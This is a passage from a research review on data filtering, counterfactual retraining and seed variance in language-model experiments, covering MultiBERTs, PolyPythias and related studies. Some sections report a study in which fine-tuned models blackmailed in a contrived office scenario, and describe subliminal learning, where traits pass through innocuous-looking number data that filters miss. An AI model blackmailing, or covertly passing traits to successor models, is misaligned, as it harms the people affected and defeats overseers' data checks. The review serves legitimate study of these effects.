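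The control is easier than the real task because the finance examples are half of the data and look nothing like the rest, whereas a chatbot's habits may come from a few examples or from all of them. The methods could also remove as many examples as there were bad ones in the data. If they had removed only 10 percent, even a perfect judge would have left 4,800 finance examples out of 10,800, and the model would probably have stayed misaligned. So the control shows that the judge can recognise a conspicuous source, but not that removing 10 percent of the data is enough to eliminate a behaviour.

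### Why removal might fail

Filtering may do no better than random removal because many examples each contribute a little to the behaviour. If thousands of answers each push the model slightly towards balanced framing, removing the top 10 percent leaves most of their combined effect in place. The behaviour may also have been there before fine-tuning, with almost any chat-like training bringing it out. Selecting the wrong examples or removing too few would give the same null result.

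Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation, and their best evidence is how much the mid-train can already do. It gave a usable assistant-style answer to only 14.5 percent of the questions, compared with 49 percent for their fine-tuned model. But when they started its answers with "Okay," as its reasoning often begins, or counted only the usable answers, the gap to the fine-tuned model shrank for most behaviours and disappeared for some. The fine-tuning had mainly taught the model to stay in role, so for those behaviours a filter had nothing to remove.

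This doesn't explain the sympathy phrase. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off fine-tuned answers just before the behaviour appeared and let both models continue. The results suggest that fine-tuning taught both refusal and validation of feelings, but filtering reduced only refusal. When they started instead from the checkpoint before mid-training, removing 10 percent of the data reduced validation somewhat, which suggests that mid-training contributed.

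The selection method may also explain why filtering did no better than random removal for this phrase. The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging, so an answer that says "your feelings are valid" but shows no deference might not rank in the top 2,500. Deleting the roughly 50 matching examples with a plain text search would test this with little work beyond retraining.

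Planting behaviours in the OLMo data itself would separate the explanations better than the finance test. A researcher could invent a habit that the mid-train never shows, such as ending answers with an odd sign-off, and plant it in three ways:

| Planted version | If filtering 10% fails to remove it |
|---|---|
| In 1% of the examples | The ranking methods are missing the source |
| In 20% of the examples | The removal is too small, if a 25% removal works |
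| Faintly, in every example | Expected, since there is no subset to remove |

If filtering removes the 1 percent version of a planted habit but not the real behaviours, bad selection is a less likely reason that those behaviours persist. The planted habits can't show whether a behaviour was present before fine-tuning, so the researcher also needs the starting checkpoint's scores.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

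Deleting an example only removes a push towards a behaviour, while replacing its answer with one from a model without the behaviour also pushes against it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) uses replacement in its main experiments. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning set, with answers from different teacher models. They tested for traits including date confusion (doubting that the year is 2026) and blackmail in a contrived office scenario.

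Date confusion and blackmail both appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from OLMo's original data or from two other companies' models. So the traits came largely from the teacher's answers and weren't fixed during Flash's pretraining. For date confusion, the team picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved roleplay. Each trait appeared when its group of prompts had Gemini answers and the rest had OLMo answers, but not when the sources were reversed. But when the team dropped the group and kept Gemini answers on all the other prompts, the trait remained.

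A deletion experiment alone would therefore have suggested that the date examples don't matter. Those examples are enough to cause date confusion, but so are the rest of Gemini's answers, unless the model is also trained on answers to the date prompts that teach the opposite. The reflexive experiment in the first section could mislead in the same way.

### How to read a null result

When a filter appears to do no better than random removal, it may have no effect of its own, or the experiment may be too noisy to detect one. Suppose each run's score is the share of 100 answers that show the behaviour, and it is around 50 percent. The standard error is then 5 points for each run and about 7 for the difference between a filtered run and a random-removal run. The real difference must be about 20 points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level,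 or about 28 points if seeds add another 5 points of standard deviation to each run. Asking every model the same questions reduces this noise a little.

Rosser and Lee don't report the number of seeds, and retraining dominated their costs, so they probably ran each condition once. Their null result for any single behaviour is therefore compatible with a moderate effect. The same result across six behaviours and four methods is more persuasive, because a filter with a moderate effect on every behaviour should have beaten random removal most of the time. But the four comparisons for each behaviour share a random-removal run, so one unrepresentative run would affect all four.

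To claim that filtering does nothing, a researcher has to show that its effect is small, which is harder than failing to show that it is large. She should decide beforehand what difference would be negligible, say 5 points either way, and run enough seeds for the confidence interval of the specific effect to fit inside that range.

### Leaks that look like random numbers

All of these filters rely on something in an example to reveal its effect on the model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that such a sign can be missing. They gave a teacher model a trait and had it generate data unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on the data sometimes acquired the trait anyway, an effect they called subliminal learning.

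Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the best-known subliminal learning experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The teacher's instructions said that it loved cats, and it then continued sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators. The student started from the same model, trained on 10,000 of these answers without the cat instructions, and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. Mentions of cats rose from 9.5 to 39.0 percent. In a version about eagles with a larger LoRA rank, mentions rose from 4.7 to 71.9 percent.

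The cat preference is fragile. It peaked at rank 8 and was gone by rank 128, where the rate fell to 1.4 percent. It also largely disappeared when the test used a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the one in training. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the numbers mattered much more than the seed for training the student. A researcher who trains five students on one set of numbers would therefore underestimate the variance, as would one who reuses a single draw of randomly removed sentences.

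Number training alone can change a preference, so the right comparison is a student trained on numbers from the same teacher without the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) uses a similar control for a skill. A teacher trained to count letters reached 97.6 percent accuracy and then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers got better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than the teacher. A control student, trained with the same prompts and seed on the original model's answers, stayed at the original model's accuracy of 26.6 percent.

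### Does the student need the teacher's initial weights?

A short calculation shows why the two models' starting point might matter. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both start from and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. On any piece of text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

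$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. The argument covers only small steps, and a move towards the teacher's weights may be too small to change an answer about cats. If the student starts from other weights, the difference in outputs is no longer $J\delta$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

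Experiments support part of this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, which the student learns from the teacher's numbers. Directions from one model predicted another model's numbers poorly. In *Beyond Owls*, a student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent at letter counting, against 9.3 percent for its control. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student has to share the teacher's initial weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the signal.

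The newest evidence suggests that shared weights help but aren't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used copies of two open models, Pythia (160 million weights) and OLMo, that differ in their initial weights, their pretraining data or both. Where the data differs, the Pythia copies saw the same data in a different order, while the OLMo copies saw a different corpus. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

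| Teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Pretraining data only | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the students that didn't beat every control, so they overstate the typical gain. Transfer still occurs between different models, but it is much weaker. For OLMo, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing nothing. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, whereas Nief and colleagues had found that the effect disappears without LoRA.

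Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer, but OLMo students showed only 5 to 36 percent. A filter could in principle detect unusual number frequencies, but only if the researcher thought to look for them and had clean data for comparison.

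These results weaken one of Google DeepMind's arguments against subliminal learning, that Gemini 3.1 Pro's traits spread to Gemini 3 Flash even though the two models have different initial weights. The team's other evidence is stronger. The student blackmailed more than its teacher but showed less date confusion, which simple copying would not produce.

Subliminal learning probably isn't the main reason that Rosser and Lee's filters failed either. The answers in OLMo's fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and subliminal transfer between different models is usually weak. The risk is higher when a model generates data for its own successor, and reading the examples won't reveal it. To remove such a teacher's influence, researchers need a record of which model wrote each example, so that they can delete examples by source instead of by content.

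## Gender-swapped pretraining data tested with 25 seeds

Most of the experiments described so far used one to five seeds. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues used 25 in a study of gender bias that set the standard for separating the effect of altered data from the effect of the seed. Each model has about 110 million weights, which is small today, but researchers still seldom pretrain so many copies of one model.

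### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT-Base models on Wikipedia and a collection of books, changing only the seed. Each model took about 1,700 TPU-hours (a TPU is Google's AI chip). They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage.

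On most tasks the original BERT scored between the best and the worst of the 25 new models. It beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than them on SQuAD. On the second version of SQuAD the new models were ahead by 1.9 to 2.9 points (a 95 percent interval). Part of that gap comes from training the new models for two million steps instead of the original's one million. New models stopped at one million steps matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE.

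The spread among the 25 models depends on the test. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated it on three GLUE tasks, using one fine-tuning run per model.

| Task | Test items | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.2 points |
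| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 872 | 92.0% | 0.5 points |
| RTE (like MNLI, with little training data) | 277 | 62.8% | 6.1 points |

Much of this spread comes from the fine-tuning seed, which accounts for more of the variance than the pretraining seed on all three tasks when both vary. The pretraining seed can matter more when the test differs from the training data. HANS tests whether models fine-tuned on MNLI rely on shallow cues such as shared words. On its hardest questions, accuracy ranged over nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds, although the same models scored almost the same on MNLI. Minimal pairs are closer to HANS than to MNLI, since language models are not trained on them directly. A small spread on ordinary benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a grammar or bias score is stable.

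### Swapping gendered words

Sellam and colleagues used their models to test counterfactual data augmentation, which *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced. A program replaces each word on a list of gendered pairs with its partner, so "The woman repaired the engine" becomes "The man repaired the engine." A model that reads both sentences gets no evidence from them about which gender is associated with engines. The swap keeps the text's length and nearly all of its content, so it avoids two of the confounds that filtering creates by deleting text.

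Swapping gendered words creates other confounds. English uses "her" where it would use either "his" or "him" for a man, so a crude swap that always replaces "her" with the same word produces bad grammar. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", as *It's All in the Name* (2019) points out. It also describes a rule against changing words that refer to a named person, because otherwise a text about Elizabeth would call her a king. Crudely swapped training text therefore contains some ungrammatical and some false sentences, and these might cause a change in the model's behaviour.

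First names can also still carry gender information after the swap. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) swapped gendered words in English Wikipedia and pretrained BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, on the original and swapped sentences together. They had the model fill in blanks in sentences about a person and counted the completions that depended on the person's gender. The count fell from 1.0 to 0.1 per sentence template for nouns such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for first names, which were not on the swap list.

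Sellam and colleagues applied the text that Webster and colleagues had made in two ways:

- **Incremental:** continue training each of the 25 models for 50,000 more steps on the altered text.
- **From scratch:** train 25 new models on the altered text for the full two million steps.

Only the from-scratch version is counterfactual retraining in the strict sense. The incremental version costs about a fortieth as much per model.

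### The bias score

The test is coreference resolution, working out what a pronoun refers to. For each pretrained model, Sellam and colleagues froze the weights and trained a small classifier on top to link pronouns to nouns, repeating this five times with different seeds. The test sentences come from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences built around 60 occupations. A sentence in this style would be "The plumber told the customer that she would be late," with other versions using "he" and "they".

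For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more readily the system linked the occupation to "she" than to "he". The bias score $r$ is the correlation, across the 60 occupations, between that difference and the share of women in the occupation according to US labour statistics. A score of 0 means no linear relationship, and a score of 1 means a perfect positive one.

$r$ is a correlation, so it does not reflect the size of the differences. If augmentation halved the gap between "she" and "he" for every occupation, $r$ would stay the same. Webster and colleagues had this problem on another test, where the correlation was about 0.7 for every model, and reported the slope of the line instead.

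The bias also comes from the classifier's training data, OntoNotes, a standard collection of labelled text. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) reports that over 80 percent of the entities that gendered pronouns refer to in OntoNotes are male. Sellam and colleagues did not alter OntoNotes, so swapping words only in the pretraining text could not be expected to bring $r$ to zero.

### What one seed would have suggested

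Before this study, the evidence for augmentation came from single checkpoints. Webster and colleagues reported that it lowered the bias score of BERT-Large from 0.37 ± 0.03 to 0.25 ± 0.08. The error bars cover only five restarts of the classifier. Each score comes from one pretrained model, and the two models had different initial weights.

The 25 BERT-Base models were pretrained on the same data with different seeds. Their average $r$ per seed had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pretraining seed made no difference, noise from the classifier would have produced a standard deviation of only 0.05. Sellam and colleagues checked that the seed mattered by training 25 classifiers on each of a few pretrained models. Seed 0 averaged 0.368 and seed 1 averaged 0.571, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.009$).

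A researcher who used only seed 1 for the original data and seed 0 for the altered data would have reported a large reduction in bias from an intervention that did nothing. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference between two independent models has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A drop at least as large as the incremental version's would then occur by chance in about 15 percent of single-seed comparisons.

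With 25 seeds, the averages were as follows.

| Models | Bias score $r$ | Coreference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.423 | 62.6% |
| Incremental | 0.261 | 62.3% |
| From scratch | 0.192 | 62.2% |

Sellam and colleagues give one-sided p-values rather than intervals for the effect on bias. If the estimates are normally distributed, those p-values correspond to the approximate intervals below.

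| Comparison | Change in $r$ | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental minus original | −0.162 | 0.001 | −0.26 to −0.06 |
| From scratch minus incremental | −0.064 | 0.132 | −0.18 to +0.05 |

The incremental version clearly lowered the score, and did so for most seeds. Webster and colleagues therefore had the direction right and the size roughly right, though their comparison of two models couldn't have established either. It is unclear whether the from-scratch version lowers the score further, since the interval runs from a further drop as large as the first to a slight increase. If only one model of each kind had been trained, the from-scratch model would have looked worse than the incremental one about three times in ten, judging by the spread that the p-values imply.

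Using 25 seeds does not remove the confounds in the design. The incremental models trained for 50,000 more steps than the originals, and no control group received the same extra training on unswapped text, so the extra training itself could have affected the score. Webster and colleagues also continued training the public BERT-Large on ordinary Wikipedia text, with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and its score fell from 0.37 to 0.10. They credit the dropout, which is plausible, but the result shows that a short extra phase of training can change this score substantially.

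The paper doesn't compare the from-scratch models with the originals, which is the comparison closest to the rest of this literature. Subtracting the averages gives a drop of about 0.23. However, the from-scratch models also had 20 hidden words to fill in per text sequence instead of 80, and the altered text came from Wikipedia alone. The drop therefore combines the effects of these changes with that of the swapped words.

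### Resampling seeds and test items

A score averaged over 25 models and 60 occupations is uncertain for two reasons. Other seeds would have given other models, and another list of occupations would have given another test. An ordinary bootstrap deals with one of these: it draws new samples from the data at hand, with replacement, and sees how much the average moves. The multi-bootstrap draws from both. For $n_s$ seeds and $n_x$ test items it works like this:

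1. Draw $n_s$ seeds at random from the seeds in the study, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ test items in the same way.
3. Recompute the score using only the drawn seeds and items.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times (the paper uses 1,000).
5. Sort the results. The middle 95 percent of them form the confidence interval, and the share that fall on the wrong side of zero is the p-value.

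When the score is an average over items, step 3 computes

$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} \ell(x_i^*, s_j^*)$$

Here $\ell(x, s)$ is the result of the model with seed $s$ on item $x$, and the stars mark drawn seeds and items. For a correlation like $r$, step 3 recomputes it on the drawn occupations. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure first averages over those runs.

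As a small example, suppose the reflexive experiment had three seeds and four minimal pairs, and each cell gives the result before and after filtering.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | right → wrong | right → wrong | right → right |
| Pair 2 | right → wrong | right → right | wrong → wrong |
| Pair 3 | right → right | right → right | right → right |
| Pair 4 | wrong → wrong | right → right | wrong → right |

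The full-corpus networks got 9 of 12 answers right and the filtered ones got 7, a drop of about 17 points. One draw might be seeds 1, 1 and 3 with pairs 1, 2, 2 and 4. On these pairs, seed 1 has three fewer correct answers after filtering and counts twice, while seed 3 has one more. The net change is −5 out of 12, a drop of 42 points. Another draw might be seeds 2, 3 and 3 with pairs 1, 3, 4 and 4. Here seed 2 has one fewer correct answer, while seed 3 has two more and counts twice, so accuracy rises by 25 points.

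The example is small enough to go through every possible draw instead of sampling. There are 27 ways to draw the seeds and 256 ways to draw the pairs, for a total of 6,912 combinations.

| Drawn at random | 95% interval (points) | Draws in which accuracy didn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −50 to +25 | 26% |
| Pairs only | −50 to +17 | 26% |
| Both | −75 to +33 | 33% |

Ignoring either source of uncertainty makes the result look firmer than it is. When Sellam and colleagues compared the from-scratch and incremental versions on the real data and resampled only the seeds, they got $p = 0.005$, which most readers would take as proof that training from scratch helps. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The 0.053 comes from treating the 25 seeds as fixed, so even an unlimited number of further seeds would probably have left the comparison short of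 significance. A longer list of occupations would have helped more.

The multi-bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. Drawing from $n$ values with replacement understates the variance of their average by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. The error is negligible for 25 seeds, but with three the estimate is a third too low. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, a 95 percent interval of this type contained the true difference only 84 percent of the time with two runs per method, when most of the variation came from differences between seeds. With five to eight runs, it did so 94 to 95 percent of the time. For three runs or fewer, they recommend an interval based on the t-distribution instead. The multi-bootstrap would therefore not make up for the small number of seeds in the studies of AANNs and of "wanna", which used three each.

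### Paired and unpaired comparisons

The comparison between the incremental and original models is paired because each incremental model was derived from one particular original, so in step 1 the procedure draws a seed and takes both of its models. The comparison with the from-scratch models is unpaired, so the procedure draws seeds separately for each group but uses the same occupations for both.

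Pairing helps when the two scores tend to be high or low together. If both groups have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the scores of a pair have correlation $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, a researcher needs a fifth as many runs to reach the same precision as with $\rho = 0$. The unpaired version of the multi-bootstrap assumes $\rho = 0$. Sellam and colleagues consider this assumption safe because a positive correlation would make the true interval narrower, and they see little reason to expect a negative one.

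Continuing from a shared checkpoint should produce a positive correlation, because most of the differences between models are already set after two million training steps. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances reliably make otherwise identical training runs diverge during an early chaotic phase, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a model with 1.6 billion weights that had finished 90 percent of its training and completed the rest three times, on three separate sets of data. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent over ten benchmarks.

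Two runs from scratch with the same seed start from the same weights, but the altered data changes the first batches, which fall in the chaotic phase of training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which two networks were trained with the same seed, but a single weight in one of them was multiplied by 1.001 early on. After 128 passes over the data, the two disagreed on 5.14 percent of predictions, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. Removing thousands of sentences from the training data probably also eliminates nearly all the benefit of a shared seed.

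The scores could still be correlated, since two networks can disagree on many items and have similar totals. Direct measurements are scarce. Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 between separately trained small image classifiers that shared a seed but differed in their optimiser or activation function. With ten pairs each, neither differs reliably from zero, but there is no sign of the positive correlation that would make pairing worthwhile. On these figures, a matched design would need 36 training runs for one comparison and 28 for the other, while an unmatched design would need 28 and 20.

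So the shared seeds in the experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Sindlinger and colleagues may have helped little. A paired analysis is still valid when the correlation between paired runs is zero, but it is slightly less sensitive than an unpaired one. With five runs per group, the t-statistic for significance at the 5 percent level is 2.78 in a paired test and 2.31 in an unpaired test. If the correlation is negative, the unpaired test is risky because its confidence interval is too narrow.

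### One small architecture, and seeds that change two things

All 25 models have the same design and size, and BERT fills in blanks, whereas today's chatbots predict the next token. The study doesn't show how much the seed matters in larger models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) partly answers this with ten models of the Llama-2-7B design, each trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides fifty pretraining runs of next-token predictors.

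Each seed in MultiBERTs also fixes the initial weights and the data order together, so comparing the 25 models can't show whether the weights or the order causes the differences. The ten Llama-style models differ only in their initial weights. Dodge and colleagues separated the two factors for fine-tuning in 2020 and found that they contribute about equally, according to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). In the 2023 experiments with the nudged weight, varying either factor alone produced about as much variance between runs as varying everything. This suggests that fixing the initial weights and reshuffling the data will not remove the noise.

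Later researchers have used the models to study more than gender bias. Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, and *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) found that these runs took two different paths. The average weight fell at first in two runs and rose in three, before all five ended at about the same point. The split did not show up in the pretraining loss, so a team that watches only the loss would miss it.

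Pretraining studies still do not normally use many seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), where models were trained on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text, reports single runs for its main experiments because one set of them used about a trillion tokens. The researchers repeated one setting with three seeds. The average gain on downstream benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one seed would have been enough to measure it. The effect on BLiMP, a minimal-pair test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the baseline models differed by 1.6 points, so three seeds were too few to tell whether the bracket training helped or hurt grammar.

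## Fifty Pythia runs and abilities that appear in some seeds only

Van der Wal and colleagues trained the fifty language models of *PolyPythias*, ten seeds at each of five sizes, to find out how much the seed matters. Average test scores depended little on it. Other researchers, some using the same fifty models, have found abilities that appear in one run and never in another. This second finding matters more for retraining experiments, which usually test a single ability, such as reflexive agreement.

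### Ten seeds at five sizes

Pythia is a family of open language models from EleutherAI. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs to the existing one for each of the five smallest models, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each run trains on the Pile, a collection of 300 billion tokens of English text, for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, and saves 154 checkpoints. The seed affects the initial weights, the data order and how documents are packed into training sequences.

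The networks were tested on eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. On four of them, networks of every size did no better than guessing. On the other four, larger networks scored higher, and runs of the same size nearly always scored about the same.

The individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of one reference run, using Cohen's kappa:

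$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two networks give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, kappa stayed near 0.5. If questions have four options and the networks choose each about equally often, $p_e$ is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to about three questions in eight. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the networks had learned almost nothing. Van der Wal and colleagues think the networks were all choosing the same wrong default answer.

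The timing of learning was mostly regular. At every model size, scores began to rise around step 1,000, and tests of the grammatical information inside the networks levelled off around step 10,000. A statistical model sorted each run's checkpoints into five stages, based on summary statistics of the weights. At 160 million weights, all ten runs left the first stage at step 2,000 and reached the last at about step 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1,600 steps. At 410 million, the standard deviation in the timing of the first three transitions was over 20,000 steps.

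That figure leaves out seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, whose training loss spiked and whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average of their group. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs by measuring how far each network's next-token probabilities are from the others'. The weights of both runs had departed from the usual trajectory long before their scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy, so stopping a bad run early would have saved little computation.

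A team with three seeds cannot use the two-standard-deviation rule and has to look at the loss curves instead. Among $n$ runs, no run can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the average, a limit that is 1.15 for three runs and first exceeds 2 at six. Checking is worthwhile because two bad runs in ten is a high rate. If that rate is typical of models this size, an experiment with one run on each of two corpora has a 36 percent chance of including at least one bad run.

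### Abilities that split the runs in two

A bad run does worse at nearly everything, but other runs seem normal overall and lack one particular ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using far more seeds than would be practical at full scale.

| Task | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits | 200 |
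| Counting through 60 numbers after training on at most 30 | 250 |
| Answering exam questions (MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark) | 80 |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 |

Each task had some network sizes or data mixtures at which the runs split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it, with few runs in between.

The question task is a small counterfactual retraining experiment. To turn "The dog that can't swim can bark" into a question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb and gets "Can the dog that can't swim bark?" A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can't the dog that swim can bark?" The question examples in training fit both rules. The training data also contained statements for the network to copy, and Zhao and colleagues varied how many of them had a clause inside the subject, as the dog sentence does. These statements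 favour the correct rule. When they made up 10 percent of all statements, some runs scored near 0 on the test and others 80 to 100. Even when they made up all of the statements, some runs learned the wrong rule. The data changed how likely a run was to learn the correct rule, but whether a particular run learned it depended on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last layer to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most runs scored near 0 because they couldn't answer in the required format. With 10 percent, some runs stayed near 0 and the others scored 25 percent (the guessing rate) or more. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around the guessing rate or higher. This is weaker evidence about pretraining than the question task, since the 80 runs share nearly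 all of their starting weights and differ mostly in whether they learned the answer format.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can make a gradual change look sudden, so Zhao and colleagues also checked the loss on the test answers, which was clustered too. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the split. The same was true of the BERT runs that took two paths.

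### Attention patterns in the same fifty networks

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in ordinary pretraining. They tested the PolyPythias networks on four tasks, including repeating a sequence of numbers and completing a numbered list. In another task, the network reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and has to name Mary as the recipient. Each task was a single example, and a run counted as having the ability if the correct token was its top prediction at the final checkpoint.

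Some of the smaller networks never learned to repeat the sequence, but all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. The step at which a run learned it varied a lot between seeds, and larger networks learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, and each head sets how much weight to give each earlier token. To repeat a sequence, a network needs heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current number and copy what came next. The researchers copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, changing nothing else. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. They had picked those heads by how much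 each one helped on the same example, which somewhat exaggerates the effect. But the sets of 16 heads picked for different sequences overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for heads picked at random, so selection alone doesn't explain the result.

A second experiment suggests why the timing is so random. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output depends on 3 of 16 inputs. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever the network learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. The order in which it learned the outputs depended on the seed. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned the task almost at once. Networks with more heads did better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern.

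The number of runs that count as successful depends on the test. At 410 million weights, all ten runs pass a test with a single example. In a follow-up with several copying examples, Baherwani and colleagues included only runs that solved all of them, and their table lists seven of the ten.

### How averages hide the split

These results are compatible with stable benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark tests 400 separate skills with one question each, and every run learns each skill with probability 0.5. The standard deviation of the score is

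$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

Nearly all runs would then score between 45 and 55 percent, although any two would differ on about half of the skills. The fifty Pythia runs look like a milder version of this, with steady averages and a kappa of 0.5. Kappa alone doesn't prove that the runs have different abilities, because a network that gives two answers nearly equal probability can switch between them for trivial reasons. The sudden jumps in probability are better evidence of different abilities.

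Differences between seeds are also concentrated in rare words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs of each Pythia size. The runs grew more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each word is, and then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way. The larger networks then slowly converged again. For rare words, the runs ended up further apart than they had been before training. Retraining experiments often remove rare constructions, so they tend to test networks on the kind of language where seeds differ most.

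### What one run per corpus can show

Suppose a network scores 90 percent on the reflexive test if it has learned the rule and 50 percent if it hasn't. A researcher trains one network on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. The table shows how often she would see each result.

| Chance of learning the rule (full → filtered) | True effect | Sees a 40-point drop | Sees no difference | Sees a 40-point gain |
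|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% → 80% | 0 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 80% → 40% | −16 points | 48% | 44% | 8% |

In the first row, filtering has no effect, but one experiment in four still shows a large drop. In the third row, filtering halves the chance of learning the rule, and the researcher misses the effect 44 percent of the time. She can never measure the true effect of −16 points from a single pair of runs, because no pair differs by that amount. Three runs per corpus help, but in the first row about 11 percent of experiments would still show an average drop of 27 points or more.

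When only some seeds learn an ability, the average is less informative than the share of runs that learned it and how well those runs do. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, making the networks wider lowered average accuracy over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. The unstable "wanna" scores in PoSH-Bench may be a similar case, but three seeds are too few to distinguish two clusters from a wide spread.

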